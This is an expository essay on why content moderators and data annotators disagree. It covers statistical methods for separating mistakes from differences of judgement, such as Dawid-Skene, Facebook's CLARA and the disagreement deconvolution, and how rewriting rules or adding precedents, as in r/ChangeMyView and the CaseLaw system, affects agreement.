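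Most rule-breaking never reaches the moderation log. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that moderators of the 97 most popular subreddits removed only one in ten comments that broke widely accepted norms in 2020, up from one in twenty in 2016. Moderators may leave some of these comments up as a matter of policy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found that r/politics had the most personal attacks of the subreddits it examined and that its moderators caught a low share of them. The researchers speculate that the moderators hold back to look politically neutral. If one moderator deliberately leaves up a comment that a colleague would have removed, the log does not record their disagreement.

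The communities in the Alipour study chose to publish their logs, so their moderators know that outsiders can read every reversal. This might make them more careful or less willing to overrule each other. Forums about knitting or car repair may have fewer disputes, or different ones. Researchers can't correct for these differences from the published logs alone, because forums that keep their logs private are missing from the data.

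Collecting new votes would answer more of these questions than collecting more logs. A team could take a random sample of a few hundred undisputed decisions, hide the outcomes, and ask two other moderators what they would have done. The tools for this are simple. Stack Overflow (2018) built a web page where employees, moderators and ordinary users rated each comment in a thread as fine, unwelcoming or abusive.

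## Separating mistakes from differences of judgement

A vote count alone can't show why moderators disagreed, so researchers have developed two kinds of methods, based on different assumptions, for telling mistakes from differences of judgement.

The first family assumes that each case has one correct answer, which nobody sees directly, so any vote against that answer is an error. The second assumes that each person has their own stable answer, so a vote is an error only if it differs from what that person would usually say.

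*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) fits both assumptions into one framework, which divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the person labelling it, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. For example, a moderator who removes political labels every time she sees one has a lasting tendency. Under the first assumption, this is a bias that a good method corrects for, but under the second it is her judgement, and correcting for it removes the information the method was meant to measure. The framework includes a check on which assumption fits a dataset better. Chew and colleagues tried it on natural language inference, where people label whether one sentence follows from another, but not on moderation.

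### One hidden answer per case

The standard method of the first kind is the Dawid-Skene method, introduced in 1979. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's yes-or-no form. It estimates the share of cases that are violations (the base rate) and two rates for each moderator: the share of violations the moderator removes and the share of acceptable posts the moderator keeps.

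The method doesn't need an answer key. It starts with a guess for each case, such as the majority label. It treats these guesses as correct for the moment and counts how often each moderator agreed with them, which gives a first estimate of the base rate and the error tables. From those it calculates the probability that each case is a violation. These probabilities replace the guesses, and the calculation repeats until the numbers stop changing.

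The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow using odds. If violations are 10% of cases, the odds of a violation before any vote are 1 to 9. Suppose each moderator is right 90% of the time, on violations and acceptable posts alike. A moderator then removes 90% of violations and 10% of acceptable posts, so a "remove" vote multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a "keep" vote divides them by 9.

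If two of three moderators vote "remove", one of those votes cancels the "keep" vote and the other raises the odds of a violation from 1:9 to 1:1. The chance of a violation is therefore only 50%, even though the majority label is "remove". Violations are rare in this example, so even accurate moderators produce many false alarms. The table shows how much the chance of a violation depends on the base rate.

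| Votes of three moderators | Chance of a violation if 50% of cases are violations | If 10% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "remove" | 99.9% | 98.8% | 88% |
| Two "remove", one "keep" | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| One "remove", two "keep" | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Majority voting gives the same label in all three columns. That label is the more probable answer only where violations are fairly common, as they may be in a queue of reported posts. Nguyen and colleagues write that violating content often makes up less than 0.1% of content on the whole platform. Meta, Facebook's parent company, therefore uses a classifier to select likely violations before sending a sample to reviewers.

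The error tables matter when moderators make different kinds of mistakes, because a majority vote counts every moderator equally. For example, a strict moderator might remove 98% of violations but also 20% of acceptable posts, while a lenient one removes 70% of violations and 1% of acceptable posts. If 10% of posts are violations, a post that the strict moderator removes has a 35% chance of being a violation, compared with 89% for a post that the lenient moderator removes.

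### How Facebook used the method

Facebook built its CLARA system on this model and added classifier scores, treating them as votes from an artificial reviewer. The system estimates how the scores are distributed among violating and acceptable posts, much as it estimates a human reviewer's errors. It also draws many plausible sets of values instead of computing one best estimate, and the spread between them indicates how certain each decision is.

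CLARA saves reviews mainly by requesting another one only when confidence is too low. In one production deployment, Facebook found that it saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. Facebook's published curve of accuracy against number of reviews came from simulated answers and mistakes, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on real posts. According to the *CLARA* paper, the system's estimates of how much content breaks the rules remain reliable when the quality of reviewers changes, which is useful because moderation jobs have high turnover.

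CLARA used a single error table for each reviewer across all posts, but Facebook noticed that reviewers made more mistakes on difficult posts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built Theodon, a later Meta system in which a reviewer's accuracy can vary with the classifier's score. A reviewer might be nearly perfect on posts that the classifier scores as harmless and much worse on posts with middling scores. On public datasets, Theodon predicted the true label 1 to 4% better than the best earlier methods, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

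Posts at Meta typically get no more than three human labels each, so such a system has to rely heavily on assumptions. Theodon initially assumes that each reviewer catches 80% of violations and correctly keeps 80% of acceptable posts, because the researchers believed most reviewers are fairly accurate. It then updates these estimates as votes come in.

"Accuracy" in these systems means agreement with an answer the model infers from the votes of other reviewers and the classifier. A reviewer who reads a rule differently from everyone else gets a poor error table, and her later votes count for less. The auditing problem in Phoenix is similar, except that here a statistical model replaces the auditor.

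### When everyone makes the same mistake

The arithmetic above multiplies the odds once per vote, which is correct only if moderators make mistakes independently. Suppose three moderators all misread a certain kind of sarcasm. Their three "remove" votes then carry no more information than one, and the chance of a violation is 50%, not the 98.8% the method gives. Classifier scores can make this worse. If the classifier learned from the same moderators' past decisions, it has probably learned the misreading too, and the system will count its score as independent evidence.

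An unclear rule causes a different problem, because there may be no correct answer to find. For example, 60% of moderators would remove the Marxist comment. A simple system might request reviews one at a time until it is 95% sure, assuming that 10% of comments break the rules and that moderators are right 90% of the time. It would stop once "keep" votes led by one or "remove" votes led by three. It would keep the comment about 58% of the time and remove it about 42% of the time, reporting 98.8% confidence either way.

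More votes would not fix this. If 100 moderators split 60 to 40 in favor of a violation, the system would put the probability of a violation near 100% and count the other 40 moderators as wrong. An analyst could then infer that the model doesn't fit, because moderators who are right 90% of the time should almost never make 40 mistakes in 100. Three votes are too few to show this, since a two-to-one split is an ordinary result whether the moderators made a mistake or judged the content differently.

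Most moderation logs have only one decision per case, so developers can't compare moderators' decisions on the same case. They sometimes use automated error detection instead. A common technique, confident learning, trains a classifier on the labels and then flags cases where the classifier confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied this technique to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They showed each flagged item to five crowd workers and counted its label as wrong if fewer than three confirmed it. On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all the labels were wrong.

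Confident learning can save a lot of checking, but it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true category. This assumption is doubtful in moderation, because a moderator is more likely to miss a veiled insult than a slur even when both break the same rule. The method also works only if most of the classifier's training labels are right.

Larson and Leach (2026) tested what happens when labels are consistently wrong. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, they audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The original release did not define the categories, so the researchers wrote definitions. Seven student volunteers then checked every document over about two years, and the project lead reviewed each label that they rejected or were unsure about.

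The review found that 11.8% of the labels in the test set were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated between 2% and 6%, depending on the classifier used. It found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the bad labels, and it found the fewest with the most accurate classifier.

This is because the errors followed a pattern. Nearly a third of the documents labeled as letters were mislabeled, and 84% of those the team could reassign to another category were memos. A classifier trained on thousands of memos marked "letter" learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels. The collection also included pages containing only a notice that an image was not available online, most of them labeled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement.

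Moderation can easily produce the pattern seen in the scanned documents. If a whole team wrongly believes that Rule 2 doesn't cover political labels, a classifier trained on its decisions will keep the Marxist comment with high confidence and flag no errors in the log. Facebook lost its 2017 guidance on dangerous individuals and organisations, which could have caused errors of this kind. Somebody has to write the rule down and compare decisions with it to find them.

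### One stable answer per person

Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, argues for assuming that people usually give their best judgement and that more than one answer may be reasonable. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. Dataset builders still need a way to remove real mistakes without also removing minority opinions.

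In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) separate mistakes from differences of judgement by checking how often raters contradict themselves. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if they labelled the same comment many times, paying attention each time and not remembering their earlier answers. The flip rate, f, is the chance that any single answer differs from the primary label.

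Nobody can observe a primary label directly, but one can ask a rater the same question twice. In a yes-or-no task, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip. The chance of that, r, is 2f(1-f). Solving for f gives:

f = (1 - √(1 - 2r)) / 2

The main test used comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had paid crowd raters to label for toxicity. The dataset has 1.8 million comments with four to ten raters each, and about 100,000 repeat labels in which a rater judged the same comment again. The repeats were too few to estimate a flip rate for each comment, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments with similar vote shares and estimated one rate per group. Where between 55% and 60% of raters had said "toxic", raters contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeats (r = 0.291), which gives a flip rate of 0.176.

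The next step is to remove the flips from the vote share. If t is the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic", the observed share p is made up of those raters when they don't flip and the others when they do, so p = t(1-f) + (1-t)f. Rearranged, this becomes:

t = (p - f) / (1 - 2f)

If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the corrected share is t = (0.6 - 0.176)/(1 - 0.352), or about 65%.

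Gordon and colleagues report 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% non-primary labels for the same comment. These figures are consistent with the split of 65% toxic and 35% not toxic, which counts each rater once, by primary label. The 54%, 28% and 18% are shares of all the answers given, including flips. About 82% of answers are primary labels, and 65% and 35% of that 82% are roughly 54% and 28%. When the researchers then draw labels for a new test set, they discard the 18%, which returns the split to about 65 to 35.

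The correction barely changes how divided this comment looks. Two raters drawn at random would disagree 48% of the time before it and 45% after. Flips in both directions mostly cancel out when the split is fairly even. The correction matters much more when there are few dissenters. If one rater in ten says "toxic" and the flip rate is above 10%, the formula gives a negative share, which the method sets to zero. The method then treats the comment as unanimous, as a majority vote would.

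When a dataset has no repeats, Gordon and colleagues estimate the flip rate by predicting each rater's answers from those of raters with similar habits and treating the prediction errors as flips. This is less reliable, because a rater with unusual but firm opinions is hard to predict and will look inconsistent.

### What the correction does to test scores

Gordon and colleagues used the corrected splits to score classifiers against individual raters' primary labels instead of one majority label per comment. They drew ten labels for each comment from its corrected split. If the split is 65 to 35 in favour of removal, a classifier that removes the comment is right on about six or seven of the ten labels.

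They began with what they call an oracle, an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label. They also tested a real model with a design popular in Jigsaw's public competition. One of their measures was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen toxic example than to a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. Precision is the share of "toxic" predictions that match the label, and recall is the share of toxic labels that the classifier catches.

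| Classifier and labels it is scored on | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle, primary labels | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Trained model, majority labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Trained model, primary labels | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The oracle's recall means that about half of all "toxic" judgements were on comments that the majority considered acceptable. A developer who looked only at majority labels would not see these judgements.

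Labelling mistakes explain little of the drop from 1.00 to 0.73. The oracle scores 0.70 against the raw votes, so correcting for mistakes recovers only 0.03 of the 0.30 lost. Scores remain high after the correction on tasks where people agree. An oracle that picks the meaning of an ambiguous word from its context reaches 99.7% accuracy, while one that judges the credibility of climate articles reaches 62.6%.

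These figures depend heavily on the estimated flip rate. For the toxicity data, Gordon and colleagues estimated an average flip rate of 0.122 using repeat labels and 0.163 using answers predicted from similar raters. The second estimate raises the oracle's ROC AUC from 0.73 to 0.81 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

The researchers tested the method on 2,662 instances in which a rater had labeled the same comment at least three times. They treated the rater's most frequent answer as the true primary label and checked whether the method could recover the right scores from one answer per rater. It brought accuracy 27% closer to the true figure and ROC AUC 36% closer, which left most of the error in both. Its estimated flip rate was 0.112, near the observed 0.101.

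### Whether a graded score could beat the oracle

Gordon and colleagues present the oracle's corrected scores as the best any classifier could achieve. This is true for accuracy, since no single decision can agree with more raters than the majority's choice. It isn't true for ROC AUC, because the oracle gives only yes-or-no answers and ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments.

In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, "toxic" is the primary label of no raters for 70 comments, 40% of raters for 20, and 80% of raters for 10. With ten labels per comment, there are 160 toxic labels, half of them on the 20 disputed comments. The oracle labels only the 10 comments at 80% as toxic. It gives the 20 disputed comments the same score as the 70 harmless ones, and its ROC AUC against these labels is 0.74. A classifier that outputs the share of raters ranks the disputed comments above the harmless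 ones and has an ROC AUC of 0.95. If comments scoring above 0.5 are removed, both remove the same 10 comments.

The example is invented, but the oracle's precision and recall (0.80 and 0.50) are close to those in the toxicity data, so a graded score could probably do much better than 0.73 on that data. The trained model's 0.73 shows only that it ranked individual judgements about as well as a yes-or-no answer would, not that it was close to the limit.

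Recall has no such ceiling either, since a classifier that removed everything would have a recall of 1. The trained model's recall, 0.499, was slightly above the oracle's 0.494, but the model also raised many more false alarms. Gordon and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that a site has to decide whether to remove a comment and can't remove 60% of it. That is a good reason to use accuracy, or precision and recall together, but a weaker reason to use ROC AUC.

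### How consistent people are with themselves

The correction depends on repeat labels, which researchers seldom collect. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research reported whether annotators agreed with themselves over time. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the study measured this self-agreement either.

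Having moderators label the same items more than once makes it possible to test whether their disagreements are only mistakes. If two moderators would usually give the same labels and differ only because of slips, they should disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with their own earlier labels. Any disagreement beyond that comes from stable differences between them.

The main annotator of *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of French comments, labeled 500 comments a second time and gave the same answer on 97 to 98% of them. A second annotator agreed with the labels on only about 90%. If both annotators were equally consistent, mistakes account for 2 or 3 points of the 10-point gap, and different standards account for the rest. However, this compares only two people, and the main annotator marked nearly 10% of cases "maybe", so a consistent answer doesn't always reflect a firm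 opinion.

Giving moderators the same test would help interpret the r/ChangeMyView audit, in which two moderators disagreed on 14% of comments. If those moderators also changed their own answers on 14% of repeated comments, slips and indecision could account for all of the disagreement. If they changed only 3%, nearly all of the disagreement would come from different standards or readings of the rule. The self-consistency studies cited here used raters and annotators, and moderators may well be more consistent because they apply the same few rules every day.

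People are less consistent on vaguer questions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of irritating phrasing in research papers, two annotators labeled a set of items that included 80 hidden repeats. One gave the same label on 61 of the repeats and the other on 67. The second annotator also labeled 10% of the items from recent papers "annoying" in a later batch, done on a different day, up from 5.6% in the earlier one. The rate was flat within each batch. A person's standard can therefore shift between sessions, and a method that assumes one stable label per person can't account for this.

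In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored some texts for subjectivity a second time, and their new scores agreed with each other better than with their own earlier ones. This may be partly a selection effect, since the repeated texts included many on which the first scores had been far apart, and extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones. But the same pattern would also appear if both annotators had gradually come to understand the task in the same way. In that case, much of the early disagreement came from unclear instructions, even though each annotator may have applied their own reading consistently at the time.

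Repeat ratings have other weaknesses as a check for errors. A rater who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it, which makes the flip rate look too low. A rater who is undecided may change answers without making a mistake in either, and Gordon and colleagues concede that such a person might accept both decisions. Their formula also applies one flip rate to everyone rating a group of comments and assumes that raters err towards "toxic" as often as away from it.

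The most serious weakness is that the deconvolution counts consistent mistakes as opinions, the reverse of the weakness in Dawid and Skene's method. A moderator who has misread a rule will misread it again next week, so her answers will be consistent even if they plainly contradict the rule. Repeat labels also can't separate an unclear rule from a difference of judgement, since people may apply their own readings of a vague rule consistently.

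*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring and paying annotators partly according to how consistent they are with themselves. Such a score would avoid penalizing moderators for holding a minority view, which the Phoenix audits could not do. But it would also reward a moderator who was wrong in the same way every time.

*NUTMEG* (2025) falls between the two families. It estimates a separate correct label for each group of annotators and treats departures from that label as possible errors or spam. This preserves a minority view if enough members of a group share it, but a lone dissenter still looks unreliable.

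### Asking people why they differed

Votes and repeat labels show little about why raters chose as they did, so some researchers have asked raters for their reasons. For the HateXplain dataset, raters labeled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that led to their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 73% had highlighted largely the same words, and the overlap was no greater among pairs who chose the same label.

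Most of these raters apparently saw the same evidence but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places. The highlights make it unlikely that one of them overlooked a slur. They don't rule out a wrong click, or show whether the raters had different values or a poor definition of hate speech. On a site that removes both kinds of post, the disagreement would affect only the recorded reason for removal.

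On other tasks, people more often disagree because they are answering different questions. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked raters whether one sentence follows from another and why. Raters who disagreed had often judged different points in the same text. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) likewise found that annotators who reasoned similarly usually chose the same label. But in about 13% of items in the 2023 study, raters gave the same label for different reasons. A unanimous vote to remove the Marxist comment could therefore hide a disagreement about the rule, if one moderator objects to the word "Marxist" and another to the sneering tone.

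Annotators can also be asked to reconsider their labels. For Weber-Genzel and colleagues' *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators gave labels with reasons, then judged in a second round whether their own and other people's labels made sense. A label that its own annotator later rejects was probably a mistake, while an annotator who still defends a label after reading the others' reasons probably holds a different view.

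In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three annotators answer a series of questions about each Reddit comment, such as whom it targeted and whether it criticised that target's behaviour or character. The annotators then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments, with one another's answers in view. They corrected errors and sorted the remaining differences by cause.

Before the review, all three annotators had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside differences in which every answer was right, at least 72% of comments showed no real disagreement on each question. In one such difference, over a comment about an earthquake in Turkey and the country's president, one annotator had recorded a claim about harm to Muslim Turks and another had recorded criticism of the president. The comment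 contained both. In most of the remaining cases, the annotators disagreed but accepted each other's readings as valid.

Errors accounted for 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. A Dawid-Skene model would have treated every minority answer as an error, including those that all three annotators later accepted as correct. The deconvolution would have kept those answers, but also any misreading that an annotator repeated consistently and gave up only after seeing the others' answers.

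The result doesn't carry over directly to decisions about removal. Schouten and colleagues reviewed only comments that the annotators had already agreed contained a toxic message, so the differences were about the message's content. The review didn't cover disagreements about whether a comment was toxic at all, and agreement on that question was modest across all 499 English comments, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35. The annotators also knew one another's answers when they reconsidered, which may have made them more willing to call a colleague's answer reasonable. The closest parallel in moderation is the Phoenix errors over the reason for a removal, where a conversation between moderator and auditor might sometimes have shown that both reasons applied.

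## What disagreement shows about harassment and rudeness rules

Repeat labels can't show whether moderators disagree because a rule is unclear or because their judgement differs. A moderation team can learn more by rewriting the rule and checking whether the labels change, but it first needs to know which words its moderators read differently.

### Where Rule 2 leaves room for judgement

r/ChangeMyView's Rule 2, the ban on rudeness and hostility, warns that moderators will remove a hostile comment even if the rest of it is solid, and that "They started it" is not an excuse. The table is based on the condensed guidelines that Koshy and colleagues gave their raters in the *Venire* study. It shows what they settle and what they leave to the moderator.

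| Question | What the guidelines settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the target? | Insults to other users break the rule. Insults to public figures, institutions or general categories of people do not. | Whether an insult to a group is "clearly aimed" at somebody in the thread |
| Is it about the person or the argument? | "That argument is bad" is acceptable and "You are bad" is not. | How harsh a word for an argument can be ("moronic" is "probably" too harsh) |
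| Is it passive-aggressive? | Claiming that a user lacks reading comprehension breaks the rule. | How much passive-aggression is "excessive" |
| How much of the comment is hostile? | One hostile sentence in three paragraphs is enough. | Whether the moderator must remove the comment or may let it pass |

Much of the remaining disagreement is about severity. Moderators can agree that a remark is a little sarcastic but disagree about whether it is excessively so. They also have to guess at intent, which the guidelines don't mention, to decide whether "perhaps you should read my comment again" is advice or a sneer. Context matters most for group insults. In the guidelines' example, "People who wear glasses are stupid" breaks the rule only if another commenter has said that they wear glasses, so a moderator who hasn't read the thread will miss the violation.

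One of the raters' practice questions used a comment that called another user's statements misogynistic and said they showed how gross the "incel mindset" was. The moderators had left it up, and the explanation calls the case borderline, since the labels described the user's arguments and not the user. That distinction helps only partly with the Marxist comment. Its label describes a person, which favors removal only if "Marxist" is an insult, and the condensed guidelines don't cover political labels.

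A format rule leaves moderators much less to decide. If a forum requires every title to begin with "CMV:", a moderator can check the title without reading the thread or guessing what anyone meant. The team may have to decide whether lowercase "cmv:" counts, but only once.

None of r/ChangeMyView's comment rules is quite that mechanical. The closest is Rule 4, which covers "deltas", the points users award to someone who has changed their view. Anyone can see whether a delta comes with an explanation, but the rule also bans sarcastic and joke deltas, which moderators can identify only by judging intent. Moderators also differ in how much they care about the rule. In Koshy and colleagues' 2023 study of the forum, one moderator said they preferred to let users award deltas for whatever reason they liked.

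In that study, two ordinary users also judged each reported comment before seeing the rules. For 37% of comments reported under Rule 2, one user wanted removal and the other opposed it, compared with 15% under Rule 4. Users seldom wanted to remove comments reported under Rule 4, which by itself keeps disagreement low. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.16 for Rule 2 and 0.27 for Rule 4 when "unsure" counts as not wanting removal, so agreement was poor on both.

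Users split most often on comments reported under Rule 1, which requires direct replies to challenge some aspect of the poster's view. They split on 43% of these comments, and their agreement was no better than chance. Moderators can't apply the rule without understanding both the view and the reply.

### Tracing a split to a clause

A team can begin by sorting its disputed comments by rule and then by the question each one raises, such as whether a political label or a harsh word for an argument breaks the rule. Logs rarely record that question, so somebody has to read the comments. Harassment rules will usually produce more disputes than format rules. Koshy and colleagues suggest that tags, or summaries written by a language model, could help a team find patterns in its panel decisions, though they did not build either.

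The team then asks moderators for their reasons. In the *Venire* study, six moderators from other communities applied Rule 2 while thinking aloud, and all of them sent comments to a panel when they were unsure. One was unsure how severe a comment was, calling it "sort of rude, but not really". The moderator who read the Marxist comment didn't know whether the word was an insult. Two others sometimes wanted a panel because a comment seemed acceptable under Rule 2 but should be removed for another reason. One moderator worried about political bias after noticing a reluctance to remove comments by people they disagreed with. Rewording Rule 2 could help with the first two problems but not the others.

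Next, several moderators judge the same comments again without seeing earlier votes, and judge some of them twice. This shows whether they are careless or are applying different readings. Suppose all the comments turn on political labels. Let m be the share of them that a given moderator removes, and q the average of m across a large team. Two moderators drawn at random will disagree with probability 2q(1-q), and a moderator who sees a similar comment twice will contradict herself with probability 2m(1-m). The two are related as follows:

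2q(1-q) = average of 2m(1-m) + 2 × variance of m

The variance term measures disagreement caused by stable differences between moderators. If 60% of the team removes 95% of political labels and the other 40% removes 5% of them, q is 0.59 and two moderators disagree 48% of the time. Each moderator contradicts herself only 9.5% of the time, so stable differences account for the remaining 39 points. If every moderator instead removed 59% of these comments at random, two moderators would still disagree 48% of the time, but each would contradict herself just as often.

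When each moderator decides consistently and the group splits the same way on comment after comment, the rule is a more likely cause than carelessness. The team should still check who is on each side. If the same people favour removal under every clause, they are probably stricter in general, and rewriting one clause won't change that. If the sides change from one clause to the next, moderators are more likely to be reading particular words differently, and they may not know it. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that people can wrongly assume they are in the majority, and that seeing other moderators' decisions might lead to a discussion or a compromise on the rule.

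r/ChangeMyView has already turned one such dispute into a separate rule. Rule 3 bans accusing another user of arguing in bad faith or of being unwilling to change their view. A moderator explained that the team adopted it precisely because so many users disagreed that such accusations were inherently rude. Moderators no longer have to decide whether an accusation is rude, only whether the comment makes one. The rule is also the least popular of the five. Users rated their support for it at 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the others scored between 4.1 and 4.5.

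After changing a rule's text or adding decided examples, the team has to measure disagreement on new comments, because almost any change will look successful if it is tested on the old disputes. If 90% of a team would remove a comment, two moderators will disagree about it 18% of the time, and when they do, the comment counts as disputed. A new pair will also disagree only 18% of the time, so the dispute will usually seem resolved even if the rule hasn't changed. A fair test gives some moderators the old text and others the new one, and has both groups judge the same new comments.

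Such a test needs about 300 comments under each version, with two votes on each comment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disagreement from 14% to 7%. If the test covers only comments with political labels, and disagreement on those falls from 48% to 24%, about 60 comments per version would be enough.

If disagreement falls after a rule is rewritten, the new text settles cases that the old one left open. Some moderators may still dislike the new rule but apply it anyway. If moderators remain split on a situation the text explicitly covers, they probably judge the comments differently or don't accept the rule.

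### Whether clearer text raises agreement

When Gordon and colleagues proposed separating mistakes from opinions, they doubted that a definition would increase agreement much. They cited an experiment by Ross, Rist and colleagues (*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, 2017) that used German tweets about the refugee crisis. Each of the 56 participants judged 20 tweets. Twenty-five participants saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

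Agreement was very low both among participants who saw the definition and among those who did not. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the group and the question, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Those shown the definition would have banned 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for the other group. But the share of participants who called each tweet hate speech had a correlation of 0.9 between the two groups, so both ranked the tweets in much the same order.

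The definition prohibited promoting violence against people, or directly attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as race or religion. The paper gives the claim that "the refugees will live off our money" as one example of an unclear case. A reader who is unsure whether this is hateful will probably also be unsure whether it is a direct attack.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, got a very different result with longer instructions. They distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks raters for their own views, from prescriptive labelling, which asks raters to apply one view set out in the guidelines. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and every rater labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. An earlier panel of three had split two to one on every tweet.

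| Instructions to raters | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines and disregard personal feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The figures imply that the rarer label made up about 20% of answers in the first two groups and 17% in the third, so the increase in kappa does not come from a change in how common the labels were. The earlier panels had called half of these tweets hateful, so the guidelines probably reversed around a third of the old majority labels.

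The two studies are broadly consistent. Röttger and colleagues gave some raters a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members. These raters agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own opinions did, and disagreements in both groups tended to be about the same tweets. Ross and colleagues found essentially the same thing. A short definition tends to replace one vague word with another, such as "hateful" with "abusive", while detailed guidelines can settle specific recurring questions.

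The extra detail may not explain all of the improvement, because only the group with detailed guidelines was also asked to ignore their own feelings, according to the prompts printed in the paper. A fourth group, given the short definition and the same request, would have separated the two effects.

Gordon and colleagues think much of the disagreement about harassment is irreducible because society has not agreed on what harassment is. That may be true of people's opinions, but Röttger and colleagues' raters could label tweets consistently without agreeing about what is hateful, as long as they understood the rule they had been given.

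It is less certain whether rudeness guidelines can work as well. *Venire*'s raters had about a page of guidelines, yet the paper's accuracy figures imply that, in random groups of six, at least two raters dissented on about 39% of comments. A random pair of raters must therefore have disagreed at least 21% of the time, compared with 6% under Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines. Both studies used difficult material. *Venire* used comments that users had reported, and Röttger and colleagues used tweets that had split an earlier panel.

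One reason may be that Koshy and colleagues' instructions were partly descriptive. They told raters to use their best judgement and acknowledged that not everyone would interpret a comment exactly the same way. The subject may also matter, because guidelines can list which groups are protected, but it is harder to say in advance how much passive-aggression is excessive.

The 2023 survey of r/ChangeMyView users also suggests that seeing a short rule affects how many comments people want to remove more than which ones. Users judged comments first without the rules and then with them. With the rules in view, they marked far more comments as violations, and for most rules the rate was close to the moderators' removal rate. Their choices matched the moderators' only slightly better than before, and the difference was not statistically significant. The question also changed, from what users would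 do with a comment to which rules it broke.

### Adding decided cases to a rule

Detailed guidelines usually include examples, and a team can add more by recording how it decided hard cases and why. For the Marxist comment, the team might record that a political label is acceptable as a description of an argument but not as a taunt. The next moderator would still have to judge how a label is being used, but could compare the new comment with this one.

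In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe CaseLaw, an automated moderation system that uses precedents. They built it for Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social media app RedNote. They collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which human moderators sorted into four levels of risk. Of these, 40,000 served as precedents, 5,000 were used to tune the system and 5,000 to test it. CaseLaw first condenses a new post into a short record of its main claim, topic, type of expression and most suspicious passages. It then retrieves the 16 most similar precedents.

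Each retrieved case counts as one vote for its own risk level if it is similar enough to the new post. The similarity threshold varies by case and is stricter when the hostility is only implied, so that these cases don't count against harmless posts on similar subjects. The post gets the level with the most votes, or goes to a human if no case is similar enough.

When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected precedents and leave the models unchanged. The test introduced four exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a single person that doesn't generalise to a whole gender. These exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. CaseLaw's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its average recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. For a fine-tuned language model, both averages fell from about 77% to 65%.

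The fine-tuned model's drop is roughly what one would expect if it kept applying the old policy to the 20% of posts whose labels had changed. The comparison is therefore probably better evidence about the value of new labels than about precedents. If the changes were spread evenly, moderators would have had to relabel around 8,000 of the library's cases.

Most forums also have far fewer cases to draw on. CaseLaw's macro-F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 precedents, 72.3% with 5,000, and 83.8% with 40,000. Koshy and colleagues got fewer than 3,400 training comments for Rule 2 from the r/ChangeMyView log.

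Lu and colleagues did not test what happens when moderators disagree about the precedents. A second reviewer checked a random 10% of each batch without seeing the first answer, and moderators redid the work unless agreement exceeded 95%. In a library built from an ordinary moderation log, a comment that 60% of moderators would remove has a single label and counts as much as one they all would remove. If the moderator who handled the Marxist comment happened to keep it, the system would apply that decision to similar comments. A team could instead store the vote share, or leave disputed cases out until it has settled them.

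Counting similar cases is also cruder than reasoning from them. CaseLaw stores a written rationale with each precedent, but the rationale doesn't affect the vote. In the practice comment about misogyny, the outcome depended on what the label was aimed at. A retrieval system could easily match that comment with others about sexism in which the insult was aimed at a user.

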